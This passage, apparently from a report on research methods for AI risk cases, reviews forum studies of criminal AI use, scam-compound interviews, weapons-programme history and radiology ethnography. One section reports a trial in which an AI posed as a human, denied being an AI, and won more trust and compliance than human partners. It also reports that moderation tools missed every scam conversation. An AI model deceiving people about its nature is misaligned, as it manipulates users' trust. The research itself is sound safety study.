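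A later version of the paper adds data up to 10 July 2026, with 575 more threads for close reading. From January, members began using Claude for programming on a large scale, as the software industry did. They used it mostly for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs, and beginners still struggled. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some worried about losing legitimate programming work to AI. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that the security company Sophos found a similar fear on underground forums. If skilled programmers lose their jobs, some may turn to crime, and AI would then increase the number of offenders without helping anyone commit an offence.

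### Six stages of fraud on Dread

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower subject. It uses 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from Dread, a discussion site accessed through the anonymity network Tor, dating from February 2018 to January 2026.

Dread, like Reddit, is divided into separate communities. The team started from its main fraud community, listed the 20 others that members mentioned most often there, and removed general discussion areas, marketplace channels and communities with fewer than 100 posts. The team assigned each of the nine remaining communities to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

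| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking and technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
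| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounts for 62 percent of the 1,102 mentions. Eight mentions concern the two stages in which fraudsters take the money and launder it. This fits the earlier example of romance fraud, where AI may help least with the bank account.

The contrast between 682 and eight exaggerates the gap, though, because the bank and laundering communities are small. Outside the hacking community, AI came up in about 0.14 percent of posts and comments. At that rate, the two communities would have produced about 24 mentions instead of eight, so they mentioned AI about a third as often as the fraud communities as a whole. With numbers this low, one long thread could change the result.

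The bank community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first mentioned it after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning investigators might get by watching the hacking community. A single earlier comment would have shortened either delay, so they are not a reliable basis for planning.

The study's data on users give a better reason to expect a delay. The hacking, stolen data and technique communities shared users two to three times as often as chance would predict. The forgery, bank and laundering communities rarely shared users with each other. A launderer may not know the people who are experimenting with AI.

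Assessors also can't use forum posts to count the actors in a risk case. In the user data, only 8.8 percent of accounts took part in three or more stages, and they wrote 48.4 percent of all the content. The typical account outside that group was active for less than a day. One person can also hold several accounts, and thousands of fraudsters may read without posting.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

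Both studies found that interest in AI surged after ChatGPT's release and that forum users talked a lot about criminal chatbots, but neither found much sign that AI had transformed the most serious parts of cybercrime. These findings are evidence against the claim that AI had turned many beginners into capable cybercriminals by the end of 2025.

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on where AI matters. Hughes and colleagues found the most effective use of AI in low-profit fraud and little effective use in hacking, while Sundriyal and colleagues found that discussion of AI was concentrated in hacking and rare in fraud. This is partly because "fraud" covers different activities in the two studies. The nine Dread communities deal mainly with cards, banks and documents, and none is devoted to romance scams, fake social media accounts or advertising schemes.

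The larger difference is that Hughes and colleagues read threads to find out whether AI was useful to the people in them, while Sundriyal and colleagues counted words. A comment that calls ChatGPT useless for hacking adds as much to the count as a report of success does. Sundriyal and colleagues call the hacking community the main site of AI "uptake" and say that AI "saturates" the knowledge-building communities, but 99 percent of the hacking community's posts and comments contain none of the 32 expressions. The count shows where people talk about AI, and the Cambridge reading suggests that much of this talk is speculation or about ordinary programming.

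The Cambridge search terms included the broad words "model" and "prompt", which picked up many irrelevant threads that the researchers had to sift out. The Dread list is narrower, consisting mostly of product names and specific phrases, so it would probably miss a launderer who wrote only that "AI" had drafted a letter.

Commercial counts can differ greatly from those in the Cambridge data. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million "illicit discussions" involving criminal AI toolkits. In the Cambridge data, WormGPT came up in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Flashpoint may be watching many more places, or it may count single messages as discussions. A risk case that cites such a figure needs to state what the company counted.

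### From talk to behaviour

Forum members have reasons to exaggerate. Sellers want customers, and beginners want to look like experts. Hughes and colleagues use these same incentives to argue that real gains would have left more evidence than they found, because anyone who could demonstrate a working method could have earned a lot of money and prestige.

That argument is fairly convincing for products that a seller can offer to many strangers, but weaker for methods that stop working once others copy them. One forum member remarked that the successful minority would never want to draw attention to their work. According to the Cambridge study, sellers also give away some scripts and methods once these have lost most of their effectiveness. The methods that circulate openly may therefore be outdated.

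Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents that run the daily business of cybercrime, and no market for such services, which they took as a sign of little adoption. This inference also assumes that criminals would need to get these agents from other criminals. Yet when forum members asked for bots that could browse marketplaces, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already sell. The lack of a market could therefore mean either that criminals don't want such agents or that they can get them elsewhere.

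Forum members may also stop discussing a use of AI once it becomes routine, so fewer posts don't necessarily mean less use. In the Cambridge data, talk about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to discuss it. Something similar may have happened on Dread. Posts about AI drew about as many comments as other posts in the hacking community, but twice as many as other posts in the stolen data communities, where posts about AI were rare. Sundriyal and colleagues take this to mean that AI had become ordinary among the hackers but was still a novelty elsewhere.

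If discussion of AI can fall because offenders are using it successfully, a low level of discussion doesn't by itself show that they have failed. Hughes and colleagues can tell success from failure in article writing because they also read posts in which people described using AI for it. Sundriyal and colleagues have only counts for the bank and laundering communities. They acknowledge that the near-silence there could reflect a lasting limit on what AI can do, a delay, or the way these people talk on a semi-public site.

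Prices on a forum may be more reliable evidence than its members' claims. Hughes and colleagues found members selling fake nude images of real people, in one case for $1 each in 2023, and suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work. Customers pay a specialist only while they can't easily make the images themselves. If the price fell towards zero, it would suggest that mainstream tools had started making these images.

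Forum studies miss offenders who don't use the forums, whatever method researchers use to read the posts. The Cambridge forums are open to all, so researchers can learn little from them about organised gangs and nothing reliable about states. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare Systems, a company that also collects posts from invitation-only forums. Its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163 of them, from 21 forums. They too found curiosity about AI mixed with doubt about whether it worked and whether it was safe to use.

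Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* covers a forum study that Dupont co-authored. It describes short-lived services and arguments over quality, much like those in the Cambridge data, but also sellers advertising AI calling systems as a way to automate phone fraud. Hughes and colleagues had found mostly speculation about voice fraud, though they thought more professional groups might be keeping such methods to themselves. Forums also host only part of the trade. Flare's collection in November 2025 included more than 240 million messages from criminal channels on Telegram, a messaging app.

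### What the autumn of 2026 changes

The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, after the period covered by all of these data. The Dread material ends in January, and the extra Cambridge sample ends in July. The forum studies may have described their period correctly and since become outdated, or they may have covered the wrong people from the start.

There is some evidence of change. The Cambridge search matched about 2,600 threads a month up to December 2025. If all the threads added in the enlarged sample date from the following seven months, the rate rose to about 11,000 a month. Some of that increase could come from changes in what the database collected. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that criminal forums were selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access to AI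 models. The security company Bitsight, which described the tool, also measured a 67 percent increase in talk about AI agents. Hughes and colleagues had looked for a market in automated services of this kind and found none.

It is also plausible that the two studies missed some actors. The attackers in the NCSC's warning used repurposed security-testing software, so they did not need to buy a criminal product or ask for help on an open forum. A skilled group could have adopted such tools in early 2026 without appearing in either study.

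Researchers could compare these explanations by repeating the Cambridge search on the same forums for the autumn months. If practical talk about agents rose along with the attacks, the forums probably reflected a real change, though members might have started discussing agents only after reading about the attacks in the news. If the attacks rose while the forums stayed much as they were in July, the attackers were probably somewhere else, and forum evidence would deserve less weight in future risk cases about hacking.

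Hughes and colleagues are confident that there was no evidence of major disruption to the "hacking" side of cybercrime up to mid-2026, and they advise governments and industry "don't panic". A risk case written in December 2026 can't rely on that conclusion for the current level of AI use, but their explanations of what holds criminals back may stay valid for longer. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that cybercriminals usually innovate when an old source of income closes, and less often because a new technology appears. If that is right, widespread complaints about falling profits on a forum may be a better warning than excitement about a new model.

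### Observing people who have not agreed to it

None of these forum members consented to being studied. Hughes and colleagues rely on guidance from the British Society of Criminology, which allows researchers to study publicly accessible online communities without consent, particularly when the subject is collective behaviour. Asking everyone would be impossible, and announcing the study would probably change what people wrote. Neither team deceived anyone or tried to influence a conversation, unlike the Zurich researchers who ran AI accounts on Reddit.

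Both teams had approval or followed published guidelines. Hughes and colleagues leave the forums unnamed, alter every quotation so that nobody can find the original with a search engine, and share the data only under licence. Sundriyal and colleagues quote nobody and publish only totals. These precautions protect people who may have done nothing illegal, but they make the research harder to check, because a reader can't look up an altered quotation to see, for example, whether the researchers understood a joke.

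The argument that anyone could have read the posts doesn't cover the invitation-only forums in the data that Dupont and colleagues used, where members have tried to keep outsiders away. A research team may still decide that the public interest justifies reading such forums, and the Université de Montréal's ethics committee approved the Dupont study. But the team then has to defend the intrusion on those grounds.

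The teams also differ over the purpose of the research. Hughes and colleagues say they did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime. Sundriyal and colleagues planned to share their overall findings with law enforcement before publication, and they suggest concentrating on a group of 89 accounts active across almost the whole chain of fraud. They don't name the accounts, but they admit that someone could identify prolific members by comparing sites. Helping to stop fraud is a good reason to do research, but if forum members come to see researchers as working for the police, the most serious offenders will probably be the first to move their conversations somewhere private.

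## Interviewing insiders and reconstructing past weapons programmes

Some of the largest fraud operations leave little trace on offenders' forums because their workers live under guard, but researchers can still learn from people who have got out. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia about "romance-baiting". In this fraud, someone builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The team also interviewed five victims and ran an experiment to test whether an AI could do the fraudster's job.

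### Interviewing people who have left a compound

Of the 145 insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to commit fraud. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivors' networks and contacts from earlier fieldwork. They could not draw a random sample because nobody outside the gangs has a list of the workers.

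Survivors may fear both the gangs and prosecution for the frauds they committed under duress. The researchers interviewed only people they had confirmed were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Many interviews took place on charities' premises or over secure remote channels, with interpreters where necessary. The researchers made no audio or video recordings, but took detailed notes during and straight after each interview, removed identifying details, and kept the notes encrypted or offline.

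Working from notes protects interviewees but makes the research harder to check. Readers have to trust that the notes accurately captured the paper's long quotations, sometimes through an interpreter. The team has also withheld the interview transcripts, so nobody else can reanalyse them. These limits matter little for a question such as who handled the money, but more for how workers felt about a manager, where a change of wording can change the meaning.

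The interviews followed a loose list of topics: recruitment, life in the compound, how the scams worked, what technology people used, and how they left. Two researchers then independently labelled the themes in a shared set of interviews. Their kappa score was 0.82, compared with 0.52 for the clinicians who looked for delusions in accounts of chatbot use. A high score means the two researchers read the notes the same way, but an inaccurate account could still have misled them both.

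### Who does the work, and what AI does

Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers send large numbers of opening messages and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the Line stage, they follow a playbook to win the victim's trust. In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and extract the money.

The best evidence on staffing comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficking survivors sketched its floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 87 percent of the division worked on the first two stages, and the rest handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract gives the 87 percent as a share of "scam labor" in general, but the figure covers only this division, and the team had identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries.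 A risk case should treat the figure as one well-documented example.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many insiders described the handover to senior staff. The main text says all 145 did, but an appendix gives 127. Even the lower number is 88 percent, so the finding holds either way, but readers can't tell which number is right without the transcripts.

From late 2024, the team added questions about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations. Workers pasted in drafts to improve the tone, translated messages, and asked for replies based on the chat so far. One said they spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described more ambitious experiments, such as having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once.

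Several of the 34 insiders may have come from the same compound, where one manager's decision would have led everyone to use ChatGPT. Their unanimous answer therefore doesn't imply that at least 90 percent of insiders worked with AI, as it would if the 34 were a random sample. The interviews do show that use was widespread among the gangs the researchers could reach, and what AI changed. Translation lets a gang approach people whose language none of its workers speaks, so it can reach more possible victims and send them better messages.

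Insiders also said that the gangs had not automated everything because trafficked labour still cost less than paying for an AI model to run the conversations. Gressel and colleagues still expect full automation, because AI is getting cheaper and police are putting pressure on the compounds. That is plausible, but insiders can describe only what their own employers were doing. Their comments on cost date from 2024 and 2025, so trafficked labour may no longer be cheaper.

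Even cheap automation might increase the harm less than expected. Suppose that a division's junior workers pass 100 trusting victims a month to senior staff, who have time for 120. If AI doubles that number to 200, the division can still take money from only 120 until it trains more senior staff, so the harm rises by 20 percent instead of doubling. Insiders insisted that the final stage was too important to delegate to AI, so anyone writing a risk case should examine how quickly gangs can expand that stage.

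Researchers should also state whose harm an estimate includes. The workers are victims too, and one interviewee's family had paid $40,000 to get them out. If gangs replaced captive workers with software, fraud losses could grow while forced labour shrank.

### Testing whether an AI could win trust

The interviews could not show whether an AI could perform the Line stage well on its own, so Gressel and colleagues tested this in a trial. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated human texting and denied being an AI. The volunteers did not know that either partner was an AI.

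Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They also sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The paper reports that 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human.

The paper gives no counts for these percentages. Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew, leaving 22. The nearest whole numbers are ten people for the AI (45.5 percent) and four for the human (18.2 percent), a gap of about six people. If none of the ten who withdrew would have installed either app, the rates among everyone enrolled would be about 31 and 13 percent.

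Because each volunteer had both partners, the strength of the compliance result depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied with only the AI and nobody complied with only the human. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3 percent of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four, and the figure rises to about 18 percent. The paper calls the difference in compliance significant but doesn't report how many people installed both apps, so the result on trust is firmer.

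The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app under a different pretext. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing an app for them is a poor proxy for sending savings to a stranger. Gressel and colleagues say that the compliance rates do not predict financial losses.

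The choice of human partners is another problem. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers would probably do better than university staff, because they have months of practice and are desperate to meet their quotas. The team's interviews also suggest that scam workers already use ChatGPT. To estimate what full automation would add, a trial would therefore need to compare an AI working alone with an experienced person using AI.

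After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that spotting the AI was easy for people who, unlike fraud victims, knew to look and had a human to compare it with. The deception upset at least one volunteer, who wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

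A larger trial could fix most of these problems but still not replace the interviews. It would estimate how many people comply after a week of conversation, but the researchers asked volunteers to keep talking, whereas real targets can ignore the first message. It also couldn't show how many gangs use AI or what stops them from using it more. The interviews are limited too, because junior workers often never learned what happened to a victim after the handover and could only guess at a success rate. One admitted not knowing how the other team took the money.

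Gressel and colleagues also tested two safeguards. When they told three leading models to keep up a human persona, all three always denied being an AI when asked. They then ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools, and none of the tools identified any of them as a scam. The tools judged one message at a time, and a friendly message looks harmless on its own. A developer that can see an account's activity over several weeks has more evidence. Since insiders said they used ChatGPT every day, OpenAI might also be able to check some of what they said against its records.

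### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Very few people have worked in a secret weapons programme, so researchers who want to know what limits such programmes have to reconstruct old ones from documents and participants' memories. Much of this research concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and contact with skilled colleagues rather than from text. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since few people who can do it can explain how.

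Tacit knowledge matters to a risk case because AI models are very good at supplying text. AI could remove the main obstacle if past programmes stalled for lack of written information, but it would help less if they stalled because their members lacked practice or could not work together.

When people know something they can't put into words, interviewers look for its effects. For example, a team may have complete instructions and still fail until an experienced person arrives.

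The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this approach in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They combined the history of the wartime American project, interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, and the record of how other countries acquired the bomb. The interviews covered only unclassified matters.

The history shows that even experts can badly underestimate practical work. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In the interviews, designers said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One had tried to write a classified textbook on design but gave up. Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues. In the late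 1980s, the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in stressing the judgement that came from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn readers about this bias, and they studied the spread of nuclear weapons partly to check what the designers had told them.

Mackenzie and Spinardi explain in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain tried to copy the design with the help of scientists who had worked on it, and also took longer than the Americans. But the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so acquiring tacit knowledge can't account for all four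 years.

However, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every later country's first test succeeded, which is surprising if the skill was so hard to pass on. The first tests by a second American laboratory did fail, even though its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but that laboratory had deliberately tried something new. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge played a significant part, but they do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

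### Biological programmes and the cost of secrecy

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main obstacles to biological weapons were organisational. She interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes, used archives, and did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had run part of its programme. She compared five cases: the large American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

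Her clearest example, from *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A factory in Kazakhstan received extensive instructions and samples from the institute that had developed a weapon, but still took five years to produce it. The staff made up for the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took a further three years of trial and error. The case is persuasive because the factory had money, trained staff, written instructions and state backing, but at first lacked contact with the people who had done the work before.

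Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes the skill of individuals from the knowledge of a team, which no single member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy damages both, because a covert programme keeps its groups apart, so people can't learn from each other's mistakes, and tends to choose staff for their loyalty. According to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book, Iraq began with fairly strong scientists but soon replaced many of them with party loyalists. Soviet officials' demands led some staff to fake results. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of its know-how when it moved its work out of Tokyo for security.

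The reviewers mostly admired the book, but one of them, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, raised the serious objection that it never defines success. A programme can fail to give an army a usable weapon and still be dangerous to civilians. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant, and Hymans argues that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He also questions whether the South African programme failed, since it produced the assassination weapons its leaders had asked for. Anyone using these examples in a risk case would first need to set a threshold for harm and then reassess them against it.

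Hymans and another reviewer also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. Hymans suggests that the programme's size may have helped, because scientists in a huge, fragmented bureaucracy could escape some of the interference from Moscow. If he is right, a feature that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as an obstacle may have protected the work.

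### What former cult members could explain

The Aum Shinrikyo cult is an especially valuable case for researchers because it was not a state. It released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) set out to explain why the chemical and biological efforts had different results. Their report draws on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. A second edition by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) added more testimony from insiders.

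The cult's chemical and biological efforts had the same leader, the same need for secrecy and access to the same funds, so these factors alone can't explain why only one of them worked. At the report's launch, Danzig said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This supports the idea that tacit knowledge matters more in some fields than in others. But different people ran the two efforts, so the ability of a few individuals could also explain the result.

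The case also provides evidence on persistence, which uplift trials can't reproduce. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult. One group's persistence can't establish how often others would continue, but it is a reason not to assume that a failed first attempt ends the threat.

Records of what plotters believed can help explain why they pursued weapons at all. The roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book cites an al-Qaeda leader who wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them", meaning that Western warnings had made biological weapons sound easy. Organisations that publish risk cases should consider that a public claim that AI puts such weapons within anyone's reach could increase the number of people who try.

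Analysts can be wrong about these programmes for years, and researchers have studied their mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk on her 2013 book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel interviewed members of the American intelligence community and studied how they had judged several cases, including the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. Patel, who wrote up the talk, reports Vogel's argument that analysts concentrated on written knowledge and equipment and overlooked the tacit knowledge needed to use them. An AI evaluator who only scores a model's instructions for accuracy could make the same mistake.

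### How far to trust a few old cases

Researchers can study only the programmes that somebody exposed, confessed to or documented. A group that gave up after a month probably left no record, and a competent one may have stayed hidden. The scam study has a similar gap, because it covers people who escaped, paid for their release or otherwise got out, and then came into contact with a charity or a researcher. Those still inside may work for gangs with tighter security or different technology.

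Memory is another weakness. The interviews with Aum members appeared about sixteen years after the subway attack. By then the members had been through police questioning and trials, which may have fixed one version of events in their memory. Hindsight can also distort recall. A scientist who knows the programme failed can easily remember early doubts as much stronger than they were.

Interviewees also have reasons to shape their accounts. Scientists explaining a failure may blame managers, which would make organisation look more important than it was. A prisoner may play down their own role. Scam workers may stress how closely they followed a script, since that makes them less responsible, and a gang's AI specialist may exaggerate what the technology achieved. Interviewers can reduce these problems by asking about particular events, such as what a worker did on their last full day, and comparing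 the answer with documents or with the account of someone from a rival team. Gressel and colleagues similarly checked survivors' descriptions of the division against staffing figures.

More careful interviewing can't increase the number of cases. Suppose the three smaller programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book were independent attempts with the same chance of success, and all three failed. The true chance could still be as high as 63 percent, because three failures in a row would then occur about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The actual programmes had different aims and resources, which adds to the uncertainty. A risk assessor can use these histories to decide which obstacles to look for, but can't derive a success rate from them.

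The rarity of attacks doesn't show whether the main barrier is skill or intent. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted in the years after the Aum attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack followed, which could mean that the work is very hard or that very few people want to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If intent is scarce, AI that teaches skills would add less risk than the skill barrier alone suggests, unless it reached the few people who have the intent.

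### Whether the barriers survive AI

Every historical case predates AI that can answer questions while someone works. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the barriers will largely remain. Beginners can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong, and even correct written advice doesn't give them hands-on skill. They also have to adapt instructions to local equipment and conditions. She adds that most assessments cover only the earliest stage of a programme and leave out the difficulty of combining many stages, each with its own specialists.

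The argument against her starts with a distinction she herself takes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge can't be put into words, but some could be if an expert were there to notice what the learner was doing wrong. An AI that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and ask questions about it might provide some of this second kind. We can't tell from the old cases how much it would provide, because only other people could coach the learners then.

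In the 2025 trial with novices in a biology laboratory, many of them followed an AI's bad advice at a step that needed no manual skill. A historian who had only the failure rates might have attributed the failures to poor technique. The novices' reliance on bad advice gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that beginners can't spot an AI's errors. However, that barrier may be temporary, because newer models no longer make several of those errors.

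Automation could remove some of the need for manual skill, but people have to learn to run the machines. Iraq managed to buy advanced equipment for its nuclear programme, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its staff still needed time to learn to use it. Whether AI shortens that time is unknown and can't be determined from the historical record.

The organisational barriers are harder to test, because the trials gave each novice a laboratory, supplies and legal permission, and had them work alone. AI can't make colleagues trust each other or stop a leader from promoting loyalists, but it could reduce the number of people a plot requires. Suppose each member of a secret group independently has a 5 percent chance per year of exposing it. A group of 20 then has a 64 percent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 23 percent for a group of five. If AI let five people do the work of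 20, the plot would be much harder to detect, even if the AI taught nobody a new skill. But the smaller group would also have fewer people to notice mistakes, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account it would lack much of the knowledge that a larger team builds up together.

She proposes that researchers watch scientists who use AI in their ordinary work and record which problems it solves and which it leaves or creates. Legitimate laboratories often lose experienced people, so researchers could observe whether a new student with an AI assistant can take over a departed colleague's experiments, and how often the student still has to call the colleague for help.

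## Observing workplaces and institutions from inside

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's proposal to watch scientists use AI in their ordinary work calls for organisational ethnography, or long observation inside a workplace. This method is most needed in risk cases where a safeguard depends on people. A hospital may state that a doctor checks every AI result, and its logs may show that a doctor opened each one, but neither the statement nor the logs show whether the doctor thought about the result.

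### How to study a workplace

The researcher negotiates access with managers and then with the staff, who will hide their shortcuts from anyone they think is spying for management. A written agreement should specify which rooms and meetings the researcher may enter, who may read the notes, and what the organisation may ask to change before publication.

The choice of sites and shifts determines what the researcher can see. A hospital has fewer senior doctors on a Sunday night, so someone who visits only during office hours may see its checks at their best. Comparing departments that use similar tools under different conditions also helps. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, did this with three radiology departments at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months in 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing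 40 radiologists and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. They also watched cases without AI, including some during technical failures, to learn how the radiologists reasoned unaided.

Researchers need to both watch people work and ask them about it. People often describe what they are supposed to do and may not notice their own habits, but watching alone doesn't explain why they act as they do. Of the 33 interviews Lebovitz and colleagues conducted, 21 were informal conversations during work or short breaks, when a radiologist could still remember the case. They took detailed notes during each visit and expanded them the same day. Good notes separate what people did and said from the researcher's interpretation, so that a later reader can disagree with it.

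After a few weeks the researcher will have a tentative explanation, and should then look for cases that contradict it. In the radiology study, only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results. Lebovitz and colleagues checked whether older doctors distrusted AI and whether that department was keener on technology. They found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and that attitudes to AI were much the same in all three departments.

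Finally, the researcher presents the findings to the people observed. Staff can correct a misunderstood term or explain an odd event, but they should not have a veto. If managers insist that everyone follows a rule and staff say otherwise, the findings should include that disagreement.

### Written procedure and actual practice

What people in an organisation do with the time, tools and colleagues they have (its actual practice) nearly always differs from the steps set out in its rules, training and software (its written procedure). There are often good reasons for this, since no rulebook covers every situation.

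Harm often arises when people don't carry out a safeguard as written, because risk cases tend to be based on the written version. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who looks carefully catches 80 percent of them. If reviewers look carefully at every case, 10 errors get through. If they look carefully at a random 30 percent of cases and approve the rest, they catch only 12 errors and let 38 through, nearly four times as many. Researchers can measure the 80 percent in a lab test, but they have to learn the 30 percent in the workplace, because it depends on how busy reviewers are on an ordinary day.

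### Second opinions in radiology

The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had to form their own judgement, then open the AI's result, then decide. They appeared to do so in all three departments, so the procedure would have seemed to be working everywhere to someone who saw only a log of their clicks. The tools disagreed with the radiologists in most of the observed cases and gave no reasons. How the radiologists responded to these disagreements differed by department.

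| Diagnosis | What radiologists could check | What they did when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed scans that they could scroll through and adjust | Examined the marked area and regularly revised their view |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms and patient records, with under three minutes per case on average | Glanced at the marked area and usually dismissed it |
| Bone age in children | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same x-ray again and rarely changed their view |

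The study is evidence against the assumption that professionals will weigh a second opinion just because software shows them one. People tend to take more care when somebody is watching, so a radiologist who dismissed a result in front of a researcher probably did the same when alone.

Lebovitz and colleagues call the pattern in the breast and bone departments "unengaged 'augmentation'" and argue that it is close to automation. But the doctors in these two departments mostly ignored the AI, whereas that description fits a doctor who accepts its answers without thinking. A risk case should distinguish these behaviours, because a doctor who ignores the tool gains nothing from it but doesn't pass on its errors, while a doctor who accepts everything passes on all of them.

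The bone-age tool also shows how a lab score can mislead. In published tests, it agreed with radiologists in over 95 percent of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. At the hospital, its estimate of the age itself roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, because two readers can differ by a year and still agree that a child's bone age is normal. But a manager who had seen only the first figure would not have expected staff to face an unexplained disagreement in most cases.

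Nobody knows whether the dismissals harmed patients, because the researchers lacked long-term results. The breast tool flagged a lot of harmless tissue, so ignoring it may often have been right. The lung department showed the opposite danger, overreliance. How much one radiologist had come to depend on the AI became clear only when it failed to load one afternoon. She messaged the technician, telephoned, set the case aside, and eventually wrote the report reluctantly.

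These were image classifiers, and American rules required an approved version to stay fixed. But companies release most software half-finished and keep repairing it, as Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala note in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*. A doctor who has learned which mistakes a tool makes may have to start again after an update.

### Nurses who made the alerts work

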